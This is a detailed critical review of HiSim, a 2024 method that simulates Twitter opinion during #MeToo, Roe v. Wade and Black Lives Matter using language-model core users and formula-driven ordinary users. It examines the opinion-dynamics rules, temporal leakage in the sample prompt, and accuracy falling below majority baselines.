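# HiSim: simulating social movements with language-model agents and rule-based agents

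## The problem HiSim addresses and the two kinds of model it joins

HiSim is a method for simulating how opinion on Twitter changes after an event sets off a social movement. Each simulation has 1,000 users, each representing a real account. A large language model plays 300 "core users", the influential users and the very active ones. It reads a simulated Twitter page and writes posts for them. A short mathematical formula drives each of the other 700, called "ordinary users". The developers tried HiSim on three movements: #MeToo, the controversy over the US Supreme Court's reversal of the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade, and Black Lives Matter.

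Xinyi Mou, Zhongyu Wei and Xuanjing Huang (2024) of Fudan University in Shanghai presented the method in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, with Wei as corresponding author. The paper appeared in August 2024 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion series to the association's main conference proceedings. The published version does not use the name HiSim and calls the method only "a novel hybrid framework". The name appears in the second version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv and in the title of the code repository.

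Mou and colleagues want to predict how a group of users' attitudes will change after a trigger event such as the killing of George Floyd, given the users' initial attitudes and the record of who follows whom. Each attitude is a single number, the attitude score, from −1 (strongly against the movement) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongly for it). They then want to compare the prediction with what happened on Twitter. They say earlier research on online movements mostly analysed tweets and users after the fact.

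The HiSim paper gives two reasons for forecasting social movements. The first is that most movements are peaceful, but large numbers of participants can turn some of them violent and destructive, so it is important to anticipate their impact. The second is the hope that simulation will show how to make communication among users more harmonious. The ethics statement warns that someone could use the tools to label people against their will. To address this, it suggests providing a description of the tools' limits and letting users opt out of being measured. The researchers also release tweet identifiers instead of the tweets and rename the users in the simulation.

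The opt-out is hard to reconcile with the method. To build a core user, the researchers label a real person's gender and political leaning from that person's Twitter biography, and where the biography gives no clear match, they have a language model infer the answer. The paper describes no way for these people to decline. It also doesn't discuss the more obvious worry that a forecast of a protest's impact is useful to anyone who wants to stop the protest.

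### Opinion as a number that moves

HiSim combines language-model agents with an agent-based model (ABM), a type of simulation much older than language models. In an ABM, many simple individuals, called agents, follow rules, and group patterns arise from their interaction. In ABMs of opinion, each agent has an attitude score, and the modeller wants to know whether the scores end in agreement, two hostile camps or scattered clusters.

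Early models of this kind produced agreement too easily. If people keep averaging their own opinion with other people's, and enough of them trust one another, they all end up with the same opinion. In their 2002 paper *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause quote Robert Abelson, who asked in 1964 "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that studies of divided communities report. The rules HiSim uses for its ordinary users are largely later answers to Abelson's question.

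Mou and colleagues describe these models with a scheme from Chuang and Rogers's (2023) survey, *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*. The scheme splits each model into three functions. The selection function picks whom an agent hears at a given step, such as one random stranger, everyone in the network, or only like-minded agents. The message function determines what the speaker transmits. In most models this is the speaker's own attitude score, so agents don't lie or soften their views for the audience. The update function, which this report calls the opinion-dynamics rule, determines how far and in which direction the listener's score moves.

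HiSim offers five rules, and the bounded confidence model is the simplest. In 2000 Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, proposed that two people influence each other only if their opinions are already close. Otherwise they "do not even bother to discuss", perhaps for lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. In HiSim's version, agent $i$ with attitude $a_i$ hears one random agent $j$ with attitude $a_j$ and updates as follows:

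$$a_i^{\text{new}} = a_i + \alpha\,(a_j - a_i) \quad \text{if } |a_j - a_i| < \varepsilon, \qquad a_i^{\text{new}} = a_i \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The strength $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets what share of the gap the listener closes. The bound $\varepsilon$ sets how different a view can be before the listener ignores it. Deffuant and his co-authors found that the bound largely determines the final pattern, while the strength mostly affects how long the population takes to reach it. A wide bound produces one shared opinion, and a narrow one produces several clusters that no longer influence each other. If opinions start out evenly spread, the number of clusters is roughly the width of the opinion scale divided by twice the bound. On HiSim's scale, which has a width of 2, a bound of 0.30 would leave about three clusters.

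The other four rules each change something in this picture:

- Hegselmann and Krause let an agent hear everyone within its bound at once. The agent moves to the average of all those opinions, its own included.
- The relative agreement model gives each agent an uncertainty as well as an opinion, so that an agent occupies a stretch of the scale instead of a point. Influence grows with the overlap between two stretches, measured against the speaker's uncertainty, and confident speakers therefore persuade more.
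- The social judgement model, which Jager and Amblard published in 2005, adds repulsion. A listener moves towards a close view, ignores a middling one and moves away from a distant one.
- Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder, in *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics* (2021), replace the sharp bound with a gradual decline, so that distant messages count for less but still count. In their rule people with extreme attitudes move less, trusted speakers weigh more, and a message partly pushes the listener in the direction of its own sign, whatever the listener thought before.

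Anyone reimplementing these rules should not copy the formulas from the HiSim paper's appendix. For Hegselmann-Krause and relative agreement, it gives the attitude difference as listener minus speaker, which would drive people away from those they nearly agree with. The appendix follows the formulation in Chuang and Rogers's survey, which also reverses the Hegselmann-Krause difference. In the original Hegselmann-Krause paper, the agent moves towards the average, and in *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, Amblard and Deffuant give the relative agreement rule with speaker minus listener.

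### One user under five rules

The numerical differences are larger than the descriptions suggest. An ordinary user might mildly support #MeToo, with an opinion of 0.20. For that movement, Mou and colleagues chose a bounded confidence strength of 0.10 and a bound of 0.30. A message at 0.45 is 0.25 away, within the bound, so the user closes a tenth of the gap and moves to 0.225. The user ignores a message at 0.60 because it is 0.40 away, outside the bound.

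The Lorenz rule treats the message of 0.60 differently. With $m$ for the message and $a$ for the listener's attitude, the change is

$$\Delta a = \alpha \cdot s \cdot \frac{M^2 - a^2}{M^2} \cdot \frac{\lambda^k}{\lambda^k + |m-a|^k} \cdot \big[\rho\,(m-a) + (1-\rho)\,m\big].$$

Here $s$ is the speaker's credibility and $M$ is the end of the attitude scale, both set to 1 in this example. The #MeToo parameters are $\alpha = 0.10$, $\lambda = 1$, $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The first fraction makes the step smaller for extreme attitudes. At 0.20 it equals 0.96, so it has little effect. The second fraction discounts for distance and equals $1/(1 + 0.4^2)$, or about 0.86. The bracket gives a weight of 0.9 to attraction towards the message and 0.1 to a push in the direction of its sign, so it equals $0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.42$. Multiplying these three values by the strength $\alpha$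 gives a step of about 0.035, which moves the user from 0.20 to about 0.235.

The same arithmetic works for the other rules and for a hostile message of −0.75. The table assumes that the user hears only one message and, for relative agreement, that both people still have their starting uncertainty.

| Rule, with its #MeToo parameters | After hearing 0.45 | After hearing 0.60 | After hearing −0.75 |
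|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence (strength 0.10, bound 0.30) | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hegselmann-Krause (bound 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Relative agreement (strength 0.30, uncertainty 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Social judgement (strength 0.15, acceptance within 0.10, rejection beyond 0.90) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.343 |
| Lorenz (strength 0.10, λ 1, k 2, ρ 0.9) | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.153 |

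Under three of the five rules, neither supportive message has any effect. The hostile message makes the user a firmer supporter under social judgement and a weaker one under Lorenz. Choosing a rule therefore means making a claim about how people respond to opponents, and there was little evidence to guide that choice when HiSim adopted the rules. Chuang and Rogers list no empirical evidence for four of the five. The developers of the fifth, the Lorenz rule, compared its output with survey data and found a closer match than some rival rules gave. Chuang and Rogers point out that even a good match proves little, because different rules can produce the same spread of attitudes. They describe the results of human experiments on repulsion as mixed.

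Chance also makes forecasting difficult. In *How can extremism prevail?*, Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002) ran the relative agreement model on 200 agents, a tenth of them confident extremists split equally between the two ends of the scale. In one run, 98% of the moderates drifted to the negative extreme. In another, with the same parameters but new random starting opinions, all but one stayed in the middle. HiSim starts from attitudes estimated from real tweets, which removes one source of this variation, but who hears whom is still chosen at random.

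### What a language model adds, and what it costs

A deeper limit of all five rules is that one agent can pass only a number to another. The rules treat a joke, a news report and a victim's testimony as identical if they have the same score. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* that this oversimplifies human communication. *POSIM* (2026), which presents a more recent simulation framework, extends the criticism to emotion, motivated reasoning and independent decisions, none of which a weighted average or a threshold can represent.

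A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model enough context to act as a particular person. In HiSim the context has three parts. A profile describes the user, including political leaning, how active and influential the account is, and whether its owner tends to start conversations or pass on what others say. A memory holds the user's real past tweets and whatever has happened in the simulation so far. The third part lists the actions the agent may take: post, retweet, reply, like or stay silent. At each step the program combines all this with the news and the latest tweets in a prompt, and the model outputs an action and, if the action needs one, the text of a tweet. Two core users with the same attitude score can therefore react differently to the same news, whereas two ordinary users with the same score and parameters can do so only if they hear from different people.

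The psychological assumptions in a rule-based model are explicit. A modeller can add confirmation bias to the formula and watch the population split into clusters. Chuang, Goyal and their co-authors acknowledge this advantage of the older models. Replacing the rules with a language model loses it, because the language model's assumptions about people are hidden in its training. Mou and colleagues acknowledge one of these assumptions, a bias towards being more polite, articulate and respectful than real social media users are.

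Cost also limits simulations that use language models. Simulating one event in HiSim cost about 20 to 30 dollars with GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now far behind the best. That run had 300 core users and 14 steps, or 4,200 turns at a little over half a cent each. At the same rate, using the language model for all 1,000 users would cost roughly 70 to 100 dollars, and a run with a million users would cost 70,000 to 100,000. A single small run is affordable, but setting the parameters of a rule requires many runs with different values, and HiSim describes hundreds of runs with language models as too expensive for the project.

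### The case for mixing the two

HiSim relies on the observation that a small share of social media users produces most of the content. Such activity often follows a Pareto distribution, the same lopsided pattern seen in wealth. If opinion leaders and heavy posters write most of what everyone reads, it makes sense to use the language model for these core users and formulas that need little computation for what Mou and colleagues call "the silent majority". A conversion step turns each core user's text into an attitude score that the formulas can use. With the 300 core users in place, adding ordinary users barely increases the running time until the population reaches the millions.

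This argument is convincing on cost but has gaps on accuracy. The authors support the Pareto claim with a footnote to a general encyclopedia article, and they do not report what share of the tweets in their own data came from the 300 core users. They drew the 700 ordinary users from people who had also tweeted during the event, because they needed those tweets to estimate each user's starting attitude. The simulation therefore leaves out people who followed the news and wrote nothing.

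The reason for the split also doesn't match what HiSim forecasts. It makes sense to model the writing of frequent tweeters carefully, but the forecast is of the average and spread of attitudes across all 1,000 users, where a celebrity counts exactly as much as someone who tweeted once. Seven-tenths of the result therefore comes from scores that only a formula can change. The language model can influence those scores through the messages it supplies, but even a lifelike message has no effect if the formula makes the listener ignore it, as three of the five formulas do with both supportive messages in the #MeToo example.

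## Building and running a simulation

A HiSim run starts from an archive of real tweets about one movement. Mou and colleagues took tweet identifiers from three collections that other researchers had published and, for each movement, downloaded the tweets from two periods of about a week each. This gave them about 5 million tweets on #MeToo, 23 million on Roe v. Wade and 25 million on Black Lives Matter. For each period, they picked 1,000 of the users who had tweeted.

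### Choosing the users

There is no agreed definition of a core user, so the researchers ranked participants by influence and activity. They took the 100 people whose tweets had received the most retweets, then added the 200 most frequent tweeters from those people's social networks. The paper doesn't explain why the second group had to come from the first group's networks, but a core user's page shows tweets from accounts that user follows, so 300 unconnected people would have had little to read. The drawback is probably a more like-minded core, since people tend to follow those they agree with.

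The researchers drew the 700 ordinary users at random. They kept the number low because of the work needed to test the simulation, not to run it. They had to score the real tweets of everyone in the sample to measure how opinion actually changed, and in one of the Roe v. Wade periods 1,000 users wrote 61,687 tweets.

### Profiles and memories

Each core user's profile begins with a name, gender, political leaning and one of twelve account types, such as journalist, activist or social bot. The profile then gives a level of activity, measured by number of tweets, and a level of influence, measured by number of followers. On each measure, the lowest 60% of users get the bottom label ("not active" or "not influential"), the next 30% get the middle label and the top 10% get the highest. The split is uneven because a few accounts have most of the tweets and followers.

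These labels can conflict with how the researchers chose the core users. They selected influential users by retweets but labelled them by followers, so a person with one viral tweet but few followers could enter the simulation as "not influential". They also don't specify which users they ranked to assign the labels. If they ranked only the 300 core users, 180 people picked for their influence or activity would have "not active" in their profiles.

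The last part of the profile is one of five communication roles, taken from a scheme by the public relations firm Edelman. An idea starter begins conversations with original posts. An amplifier gathers other people's ideas and likes to be first to retweet them. A curator validates, questions or dismisses what others say, a commentator adds detail on subjects they feel strongly about, and a viewer mostly reads. GPT-3.5 turns the profile, the person's biography and a selection of tweets into a short description. The instructions allow it to deduce preferences and personality, so each character is partly the model's guess.

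A core user's memory has two parts, "personal experience" from the person's past tweets and "event memory" from the run itself. Since a prompt can't hold everything, the program ranks memories by how recent, relevant, important and urgent they are and puts only the top ones in the prompt. From time to time it also has the model generate and answer questions about recent events, then stores the answers as new memories. Personal experience is optional in the released code. According to the instructions in the *HiSim* repository, a run also needs follower lists, news items, a starting attitude for every user and a phrase naming the topic, such as "the Protection of Abortion".

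### Scoring attitudes

Two tools produce each user's starting attitude score. GPT-3.5 labels a tweet's author as supportive of, opposed to or neutral towards the topic. TextBlob, a programming library that estimates how positive or negative a text's wording is, provides the intensity. The paper gives no formula for combining them, but presumably GPT-3.5's label sets the score's sign and TextBlob's estimate sets its size.

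One tool would not have been enough. A tweet that calls a politician's conduct "deeply troubling" is negative in tone but may support #MeToo, so judging by tone alone could put its author on the wrong side. The strength of a tweet's wording is also an imperfect measure of conviction. "I will march on Saturday" shows strong commitment but would probably score near zero because it contains almost no emotional language.

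Mou and colleagues checked 100 random samples for each label by hand and agreed with GPT-3.5's stance labels 93% of the time. They had already removed tweets of fewer than ten words and bare reposts of news, which are harder to label. They report no similar check of the intensities.

The timing of the starting scores is also unclear. They come from each user's tweets "at that time period", which could mean any part of the period. In the second #MeToo period, the 1,000 users posted 13,291 tweets, an average of about 13 each over the week. The very active core users must have posted more than that, so many ordinary users probably posted nothing on the first day. If their starting scores come from tweets later in the week, the simulation starts with some of the information it is supposed to predict.

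### One step of a run

A run has 14 steps. Mou and colleagues based the length of a step on the average time between users' posts but don't say how long a step is. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later system from Wei's group, gives the length as 12 hours, so a run covers seven days.

At each step the program handles the core users first. For each one it builds the prompt from the user's profile, retrieved memories, news, recent tweets and any replies the user has received. The model must write a short thought and then choose one of the five actions. The program carries out the action, updates the user's attitude and stores the new events in memory. If the user posts a new tweet, core users who follow them can see it at the next step.

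The researchers write the news items in advance and assign each to a step. Zhang and colleagues report that in the Roe v. Wade run, the Supreme Court's decision arrives at step 0 and news of arrests at protests arrives at step 11. Only core users receive the news, which affects any comparison with a pure rule-based model.

### From messages to numbers

Once the core users have acted, the ordinary users update their attitudes. They can't process text, so the program scores each core user's message with the same kind of tools that set the starting attitudes, a language model for direction and a sentiment tool for intensity. Every core user has a double inside the rule-based model, which Zhang and colleagues call a "mirror agent". At each step, the program overwrites the mirror agent's attitude with the score of the core user's latest message. Ordinary users treat a mirror agent like any other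 agent with an attitude score. The paper doesn't explain what happens to the score when a core user only likes a tweet or does nothing.

The mirror agents have less reach than the term "opinion leader" suggests. Under relative agreement, social judgement and the Lorenz rule, as the paper's appendix defines them, an ordinary user hears one agent per step, picked at random from the whole population. The chance that it is a mirror agent is 300 in 999, or about 30%, so an ordinary user hears from mirror agents about four times over 14 steps. Under these rules, the real follower network affects what mirror agents read but not whom ordinary users hear, so a celebrity with millions of followers reaches ordinary users no more often than anyone else does. The Lorenz rule's credibility term could give celebrities more weight, but the published parameters don't include values for it.

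Influence runs only from core users to ordinary users. HiSim "currently" omits the reverse because "the impact of ordinary users on core users is subtle". That is plausible for one ordinary user's effect on a celebrity, but much less so for the effect of thousands at once. The simulation can't show a politician backing down after mass criticism, or a post by an unknown person spreading until famous accounts pick it up. The omission is a particular problem for #MeToo, because so much of the movement's force came from large numbers of people describing their own experiences. Adding the reverse influence would take more than changing a setting, since ordinary users have only scores and core users need text to read.

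The one-way design saves money because nothing the ordinary users do can change what the core users write. The researchers could therefore run the language model once, save its messages and replay them to the ordinary users ten times. The replays measure how much the result depends on who happens to hear whom, but not how much it would change if the core users had written something else.

### A sample prompt, from input to retweet

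Mou and colleagues print one complete prompt, for a #MeToo core user they call "e\*\*\*1". Its seven parts contain the following:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Profile | A highly active and influential activist who shares ideas early and likes to question or challenge others. The biography supports Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, Black Lives Matter and LGBTQ+ rights. |
| Current time | 12:00 on 7 January 2018 |
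| News | Most guests at the Golden Globes, a film and television awards ceremony, wore black in solidarity with MeToo, Time's Up and victims of sexual violence. |
| Personal experience | Favours candidates who put human rights first, opposes "potential national abortion bans" and criticises some government actions. |
| Recent memory | Four messages by other users and one "like" by the activist, about the Golden Globes and about President Trump's endorsement of Roy Moore, a politician accused of sexual misconduct |
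| Twitter page | Five tweets on the same two subjects, one of them by the activist |
| Notifications | None |

The prompt then describes the five possible actions and the required format for each. The model's answer begins with the thought that the solidarity at the Golden Globes "aligns with my progressive values and interests". The model then retweets, without comment, a tweet from the page that calls this solidarity inspiring.

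The program now needs a numerical score, which presumably comes from the retweeted tweet because the activist added no text. If the score were 0.45, the activist's mirror agent would take that value and could pass it on, as with the message of 0.45 in the earlier example.

The five tweets on the page all carry the hashtags #MeToo and #TimesUp. Three restate the Golden Globes story and two restate the Roy Moore story. All five support the movement, so an activist reading the page has nothing to argue with.

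### Dates that don't fit

HiSim doesn't discuss the dates in this prompt, but part of the prompt could not have been written on 7 January 2018, because Biden and Harris did not run together until August 2020. The researchers most likely collected the biography years after the event. The line about abortion bans is weaker evidence. It would fit 2022, when Roe v. Wade was overturned, but it would also fit January 2018, when Congress was considering a ban on abortion after 20 weeks.

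The news item also describes the Golden Globes before they happened. The ceremony began at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 7 January, which is after the prompt's "current time" of noon that day in any time zone. People could have known about plans to wear black, but the news item describes guests who had "showed up". Three of the tweets on the page, timed at 20:00 on 6 January and 04:00 on 7 January, already praise the guests for their solidarity there. The times are also eight hours apart, which doesn't match the 12-hour steps that Zhang and colleagues report. At eight hours a step, 14 steps would cover less than five days.

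These details matter because HiSim is meant to forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the best test of a forecast is to make it before the event and wait. Waiting can take months or years, so researchers usually run a backtest, in which the system "predicts" something that has already happened using only what people knew beforehand. Later information can easily leak into a backtest. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they still got pages about US politics, an association that became strong only after the 2021 events at the Capitol. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the harm from leaked information as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error the model would make without that information.

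The early news in the sample prompt is a more serious problem than the late biography. Someone who backed Biden and Harris in 2020 probably had similar politics in 2018, so the biography may change few decisions. It is most misleading for people whose views shifted in between. The early news means that every core user in the run can react to the ceremony before it happens, which matters in a forecast of how opinion moves over a few days.

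The Roy Moore story is the most troubling of the three. Mou and colleagues say they added it to the news because the real tweets from the period discussed it. So they chose an input after looking at the data they were trying to predict, which a forecaster working on 6 January could not have done. The language model may also leak information, since the version they used dates from June 2023 and its training text includes much that people wrote after January 2018.

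This single prompt can't show how many of the other profiles have the same problem. Checking them would be fairly simple. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's stated reasons into separate claims and finding out when each became known. A researcher could apply this method to the thoughts that HiSim's agents already write before every action. It would not catch everything, because a thought about "progressive values" has no date, even if the model inferred those values from a 2020 biography.

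### Errors the developers saw

Mou and colleagues describe two kinds of unintended behaviour, without counting how often either occurred. In the first, agents mistook a news item for a tweet and retweeted it. They attribute this to GPT-3.5's limited ability to follow instructions and suggest further training on social media data. They say they had stressed that news can't be retweeted, but the printed prompt contains no such warning and only describes retweeting as something one does to a tweet on the page. A clearer prompt or a newer model might solve this without extra training.

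In the second, agents retweeted themselves for several steps in a row. The authors attribute this to a lack of other material. In the worst case, none of the accounts a person follows is among the simulated users, so the agent sees hardly anything except its own tweets. Real users also get information from other channels, many of them outside Twitter. The prompt may contribute, since it forbids agents to reply to themselves but not to retweet themselves. Forbidding self-retweets would stop this behavior, but the agent would still see hardly any tweets from others, and a better language model would not change that.

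### Cost and running time

Simulating each event cost 20 to 30 dollars at OpenAI's prices at the time. The language model ran on OpenAI's servers, and everything else ran on one machine with a single consumer graphics card. Most of the running time was spent waiting for the language model's answers, so Mou and colleagues expect ordinary users to add little to the running time until the population reaches the millions.

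They tested this by keeping 300 core users and raising the total population to 10,000. Their graph of relative running time is labelled only up to 1.175, which suggests that the extra users added less than a fifth to the running time. The claim about millions is an extrapolation from a population at least a hundred times smaller. It is also doubtful for one of the five rules, Hegselmann-Krause, under which every agent compares itself with every other. This takes about a million comparisons per step for 1,000 agents, 100 million for 10,000 and a trillion for a million. The paper doesn't specify which rule the researchers timed. *GASim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later found that memory retrieval and updating rule-based agents one by one both slow hybrid simulations.

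The 10,000-agent test measured only speed. Mou and colleagues tested accuracy on simulated populations of 300 to 1,000 and found that most measures, except the average attitude's distance from neutral, got only slightly worse as the share of ordinary users grew. They had real attitude scores for only 1,000 people per event, so they could not check whether a larger simulated crowd behaves like a larger real one.

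## Testing the simulation against real Twitter events

To test HiSim, Mou and colleagues built a benchmark called SoMoSiMu-Bench from the users' scored tweets. For each movement, they used the first of the two periods to choose the parameters of the opinion-dynamics rules (calibration) and the second to test those parameters (validation).

| Movement | Calibration window | Validation window |
|---|---|---|
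| #MeToo | 15–22 October 2017, when the actress Alyssa Milano set off the hashtag | 6–13 January 2018, around the Time's Up campaign at the Golden Globes |
| Roe v. Wade | 2–9 May 2022, after the leak of the Supreme Court's draft opinion | 24 June–1 July 2022, after the ruling |
| Black Lives Matter | 25 May–1 June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd | 2–9 June 2020, the week that followed |

The paper dates the Golden Globes event to 2019, but the tweets come from January 2018.

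HiSim must be calibrated on a week of scored tweets from an earlier event in the same movement, so it could not have forecast the first week of #MeToo. Parameters from another movement might not help, because the best values differed a lot. Under the social judgement rule, simulated #MeToo users moved away from any view more than 0.90 from their own. For Roe v. Wade, the threshold was 1.90 on a scale only 2 wide, so repulsion almost never happened.

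### Individual users

In the individual test, each core user acts once in a real situation. The prompt contains the day's news and tweets the real user could see at the time, and the researchers compare the model's response with what that user tweeted. They sampled 2,214 situations for #MeToo, 3,595 for Roe v. Wade and 971 for Black Lives Matter.

The test compares HiSim's agents with real users on stance (support, neutral or oppose), content type (a call for action, a victim's testimony, an opinion, a reference to a third party, or something else), and whether they posted or retweeted. Twitter data don't show when someone read a tweet and did nothing, so the agents had to either post or retweet. The test therefore can't show whether HiSim can predict when a person would stay silent.

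The accuracies are less impressive than they look because the data are lopsided. In the #MeToo sample, 2,166 of the 2,214 real tweets support the movement, so always guessing "support" would be right 97.8% of the time. The paper doesn't report this majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. The baselines below were calculated for this report from the label counts in the paper's appendix.

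| Test | Movement | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Macro F1 | Baseline macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | #MeToo | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Stance | Roe v. Wade | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| Stance | Black Lives Matter | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.374 | 0.327 |
| Content type | #MeToo | 0.701 | 0.809 | 0.199 | 0.179 |
| Content type | Roe v. Wade | 0.642 | 0.935 | 0.196 | 0.193 |
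| Content type | Black Lives Matter | 0.735 | 0.913 | 0.222 | 0.191 |
| Post or retweet | #MeToo | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.521 | 0.447 |
| Post or retweet | Roe v. Wade | 0.667 | 0.935 | 0.469 | 0.483 |
| Post or retweet | Black Lives Matter | 0.780 | 0.913 | 0.576 | 0.477 |

All nine accuracies fall below the baseline. HiSim makes 98 mistakes on stance in the Black Lives Matter sample, compared with 37 for the constant guess. The one-point shortfall on #MeToo stance means little, because the researchers' hand check of the stance labels found 7% disagreement, but the other gaps are larger.

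Accuracy rewards a simulation in which everyone always supports the movement and always retweets, though such a simulation would be useless. Macro F1 is fairer because it gives more weight to the rare categories. For each category, it combines the share of the model's guesses that were right with the share of true cases the model identified, then averages the categories with equal weight. Always guessing "support" for #MeToo scores 0.989 on that category and zero on the other two, for an average of 0.330. HiSim beats the baseline on macro F1 in eight of nine cases, mostly by very little. The clearest gains are on posting versus retweeting for #MeToo and Black Lives Matter, so the profiles seem to carry some information about who posts and who retweets.

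The paper's text reports "over 72% accuracy on all the three datasets" for the choice between posting and retweeting, but its table shows one exception, Roe v. Wade, at 66.65%, or about 1,199 mistakes. Only 233 of the real actions were posts, so the agents must have posted in at least 966 of the 3,362 cases where a person retweeted. Guessing at random, with retweets as likely as in the real data, would have scored about 88%. For #MeToo, the same method would score 69%, slightly below HiSim's 73%.

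The content test adds little. In all three samples, the number of tweets in the "reference to a third party" category equals the number of retweets. The researchers apparently counted every retweet as such a reference, so the content test mostly repeats the retweet test. The counts also contradict the paper's statement that the content of real tweets is concentrated in calls for action and opinions, which together make up 7% of the #MeToo sample and less of the other two.

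Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents struggle to write non-supportive content. They attribute this to language models tending to take clear stances, whereas real users may just share a link or mention someone. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a broader form of the problem, in which language-model agents tend to act as an "average persona" and vary too little. The benchmark is a weak test of whether agents can produce non-supportive content, because its samples contain only 15 opposing tweets for #MeToo, 38 for Roe v. Wade and 4 for Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also removed bare reposts of news, which were probably among the most neutral tweets.

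Two further measures compare the simulated tweet with the real one. Their attitude scores differ by 0.23 on average for #MeToo, 0.21 for Roe v. Wade and 0.16 for Black Lives Matter. In the full simulation, an error of 0.2 can decide whether a core user influences an ordinary user at all, because the calibrated Hegselmann-Krause bound, the largest attitude difference at which one user influences another, is 0.10 for every movement. The cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts is between 0.81 and 0.84. The paper doesn't report how similar two unrelated tweets about the same movement would be, so it is hard to tell whether 0.81 is high.

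The researchers also removed parts of the profile to see whether they helped. Removing either the activity and influence labels or the communication role lowered accuracy on all three tests for all three movements. Most drops were between one and six percentage points. The largest was 11 points, on content type for Black Lives Matter without the activity and influence labels. These parts of the profile therefore help, although the full profile is still less accurate than the constant guess.

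### Collective opinion

The collective test is closer to HiSim's purpose. The researchers compare the attitudes of all 1,000 simulated users with those of the real ones over a full run. They use four measures:

- ΔBias is the gap between simulation and reality in how far the average attitude lies from neutral.
- ΔDiv is the gap in the spread of attitudes, measured by the standard deviation.
- Dynamic time warping compares the curve of the simulated average with the real one and lets either curve stretch in time, so a rise that comes one step late costs little. Lower is better.
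- Pearson correlation shows whether the two curves rise and fall together, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match.

Each of the five rules runs twice per movement, once alone with all 1,000 users and once in a hybrid model with the 300 core users. This gives 15 pairs and, with four measures, 60 comparisons. The hybrid does better in 50 of them, including all 30 on the shape of the curve (time warping and correlation). The correlations are as follows:

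| Rule | #MeToo, pure | #MeToo, hybrid | Roe v. Wade, pure | Roe v. Wade, hybrid | Black Lives Matter, pure | Black Lives Matter, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | 0.483 | 0.704 | −0.776 | 0.361 | −0.440 | 0.125 |
| Hegselmann-Krause | 0.026 | 0.652 | −0.753 | −0.081 | −0.303 | −0.243 |
| Relative agreement | −0.069 | 0.724 | 0.081 | 0.427 | 0.267 | 0.605 |
| Social judgement | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.618 | 0.660 | 0.448 | 0.517 |
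| Lorenz | −0.466 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.439 | 0.506 |

The best hybrids reach 0.724, 0.758 and 0.605, compared with 0.483, 0.733 and 0.448 for the best pure models. Adding core users helps most where a rule alone gets the direction wrong, as bounded confidence does for Roe v. Wade, and helps little where the rule already works. Some hybrids improve on the rule alone but still fail, such as the Hegselmann-Krause hybrid, which scores −0.243 for Black Lives Matter.

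The relative agreement rule performs best for two movements and the Lorenz rule for the third. A forecaster would have to choose a rule before seeing the result.

The hybrids do worse on the average level of opinion, with ΔBias increasing in 8 of the 15 pairs. For Black Lives Matter under relative agreement, it rose from 0.004 to 0.038. Mou and colleagues again attribute this to the language model's clear stances, which make too many core users positive and pull the average up.

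Calibration probably contributed too. The researchers chose the parameters that gave the lowest ΔBias and ΔDiv in the pure models, then reused them in the hybrids, which gave the pure models an advantage on those two measures. The hybrids had better ΔDiv in 13 of 15 pairs despite this disadvantage, and their worse ΔBias is weaker evidence against them because of it.

Another weakness is that the shape measures probably ignore how far opinion moved. Correlation ignores this by definition. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers rescaled the curves before time warping, but the values suggest they did. The pure Hegselmann-Krause model scores 7.7 on time warping for Roe v. Wade over 14 steps, which implies an average gap of at least 0.55 per step, yet its ΔBias is only 0.026. Zhang and colleagues also plot the curves after stretching each to the same range. If the measures work this way,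 a simulation could score very well on shape while predicting a shift a tenth of the real size.

### Where the improvement might come from

Mou and colleagues conclude that accurate core users correct the overall trend. The comparison can't establish this, because the hybrid model also receives the news through its core users, while the purely rule-based model doesn't receive it at all. The rules can spread existing opinions, but they have no input for events such as a court ruling. Zhang and colleagues note that the simulated curves move again when a follow-up news item arrives, as one would expect if the researchers' news schedule determined much of the timing. The researchers had also added the Roy Moore story with hindsight.

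A fairer comparison would also include the news in the rule-based models, perhaps as a message with an attitude score sent to every user at the right step. Another option would be to run the core users without news, but the paper reports neither test.

It is also unclear whether the core users influence anyone. They make up 30% of the population, so if their own average moves in the right direction, the overall average tends to follow even if ordinary users are unaffected by them. Comparing the 700 simulated ordinary users with the 700 real ones would settle the question, but the paper doesn't do this. The #MeToo test with 300 to 1,000 users offers a hint, because the shape of the simulated curve matched the real one slightly less well as ordinary users were added.

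The 30 wins on shape are far from independent. According to the table's caption, the results are averages of three runs. The appendix instead describes the single language-model run with ten replays, and the messages from one such run could have been used for all five hybrids for a movement. If so, the whole table depends on three language-model runs, one per movement.

Each correlation is also calculated from only 14 points. If those points were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the best #MeToo result of 0.724 would run from about 0.31 to 0.91. Neighbouring points on an opinion curve are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference between 0.758 and 0.733 for Roe v. Wade is far too small to be meaningful with so few points.

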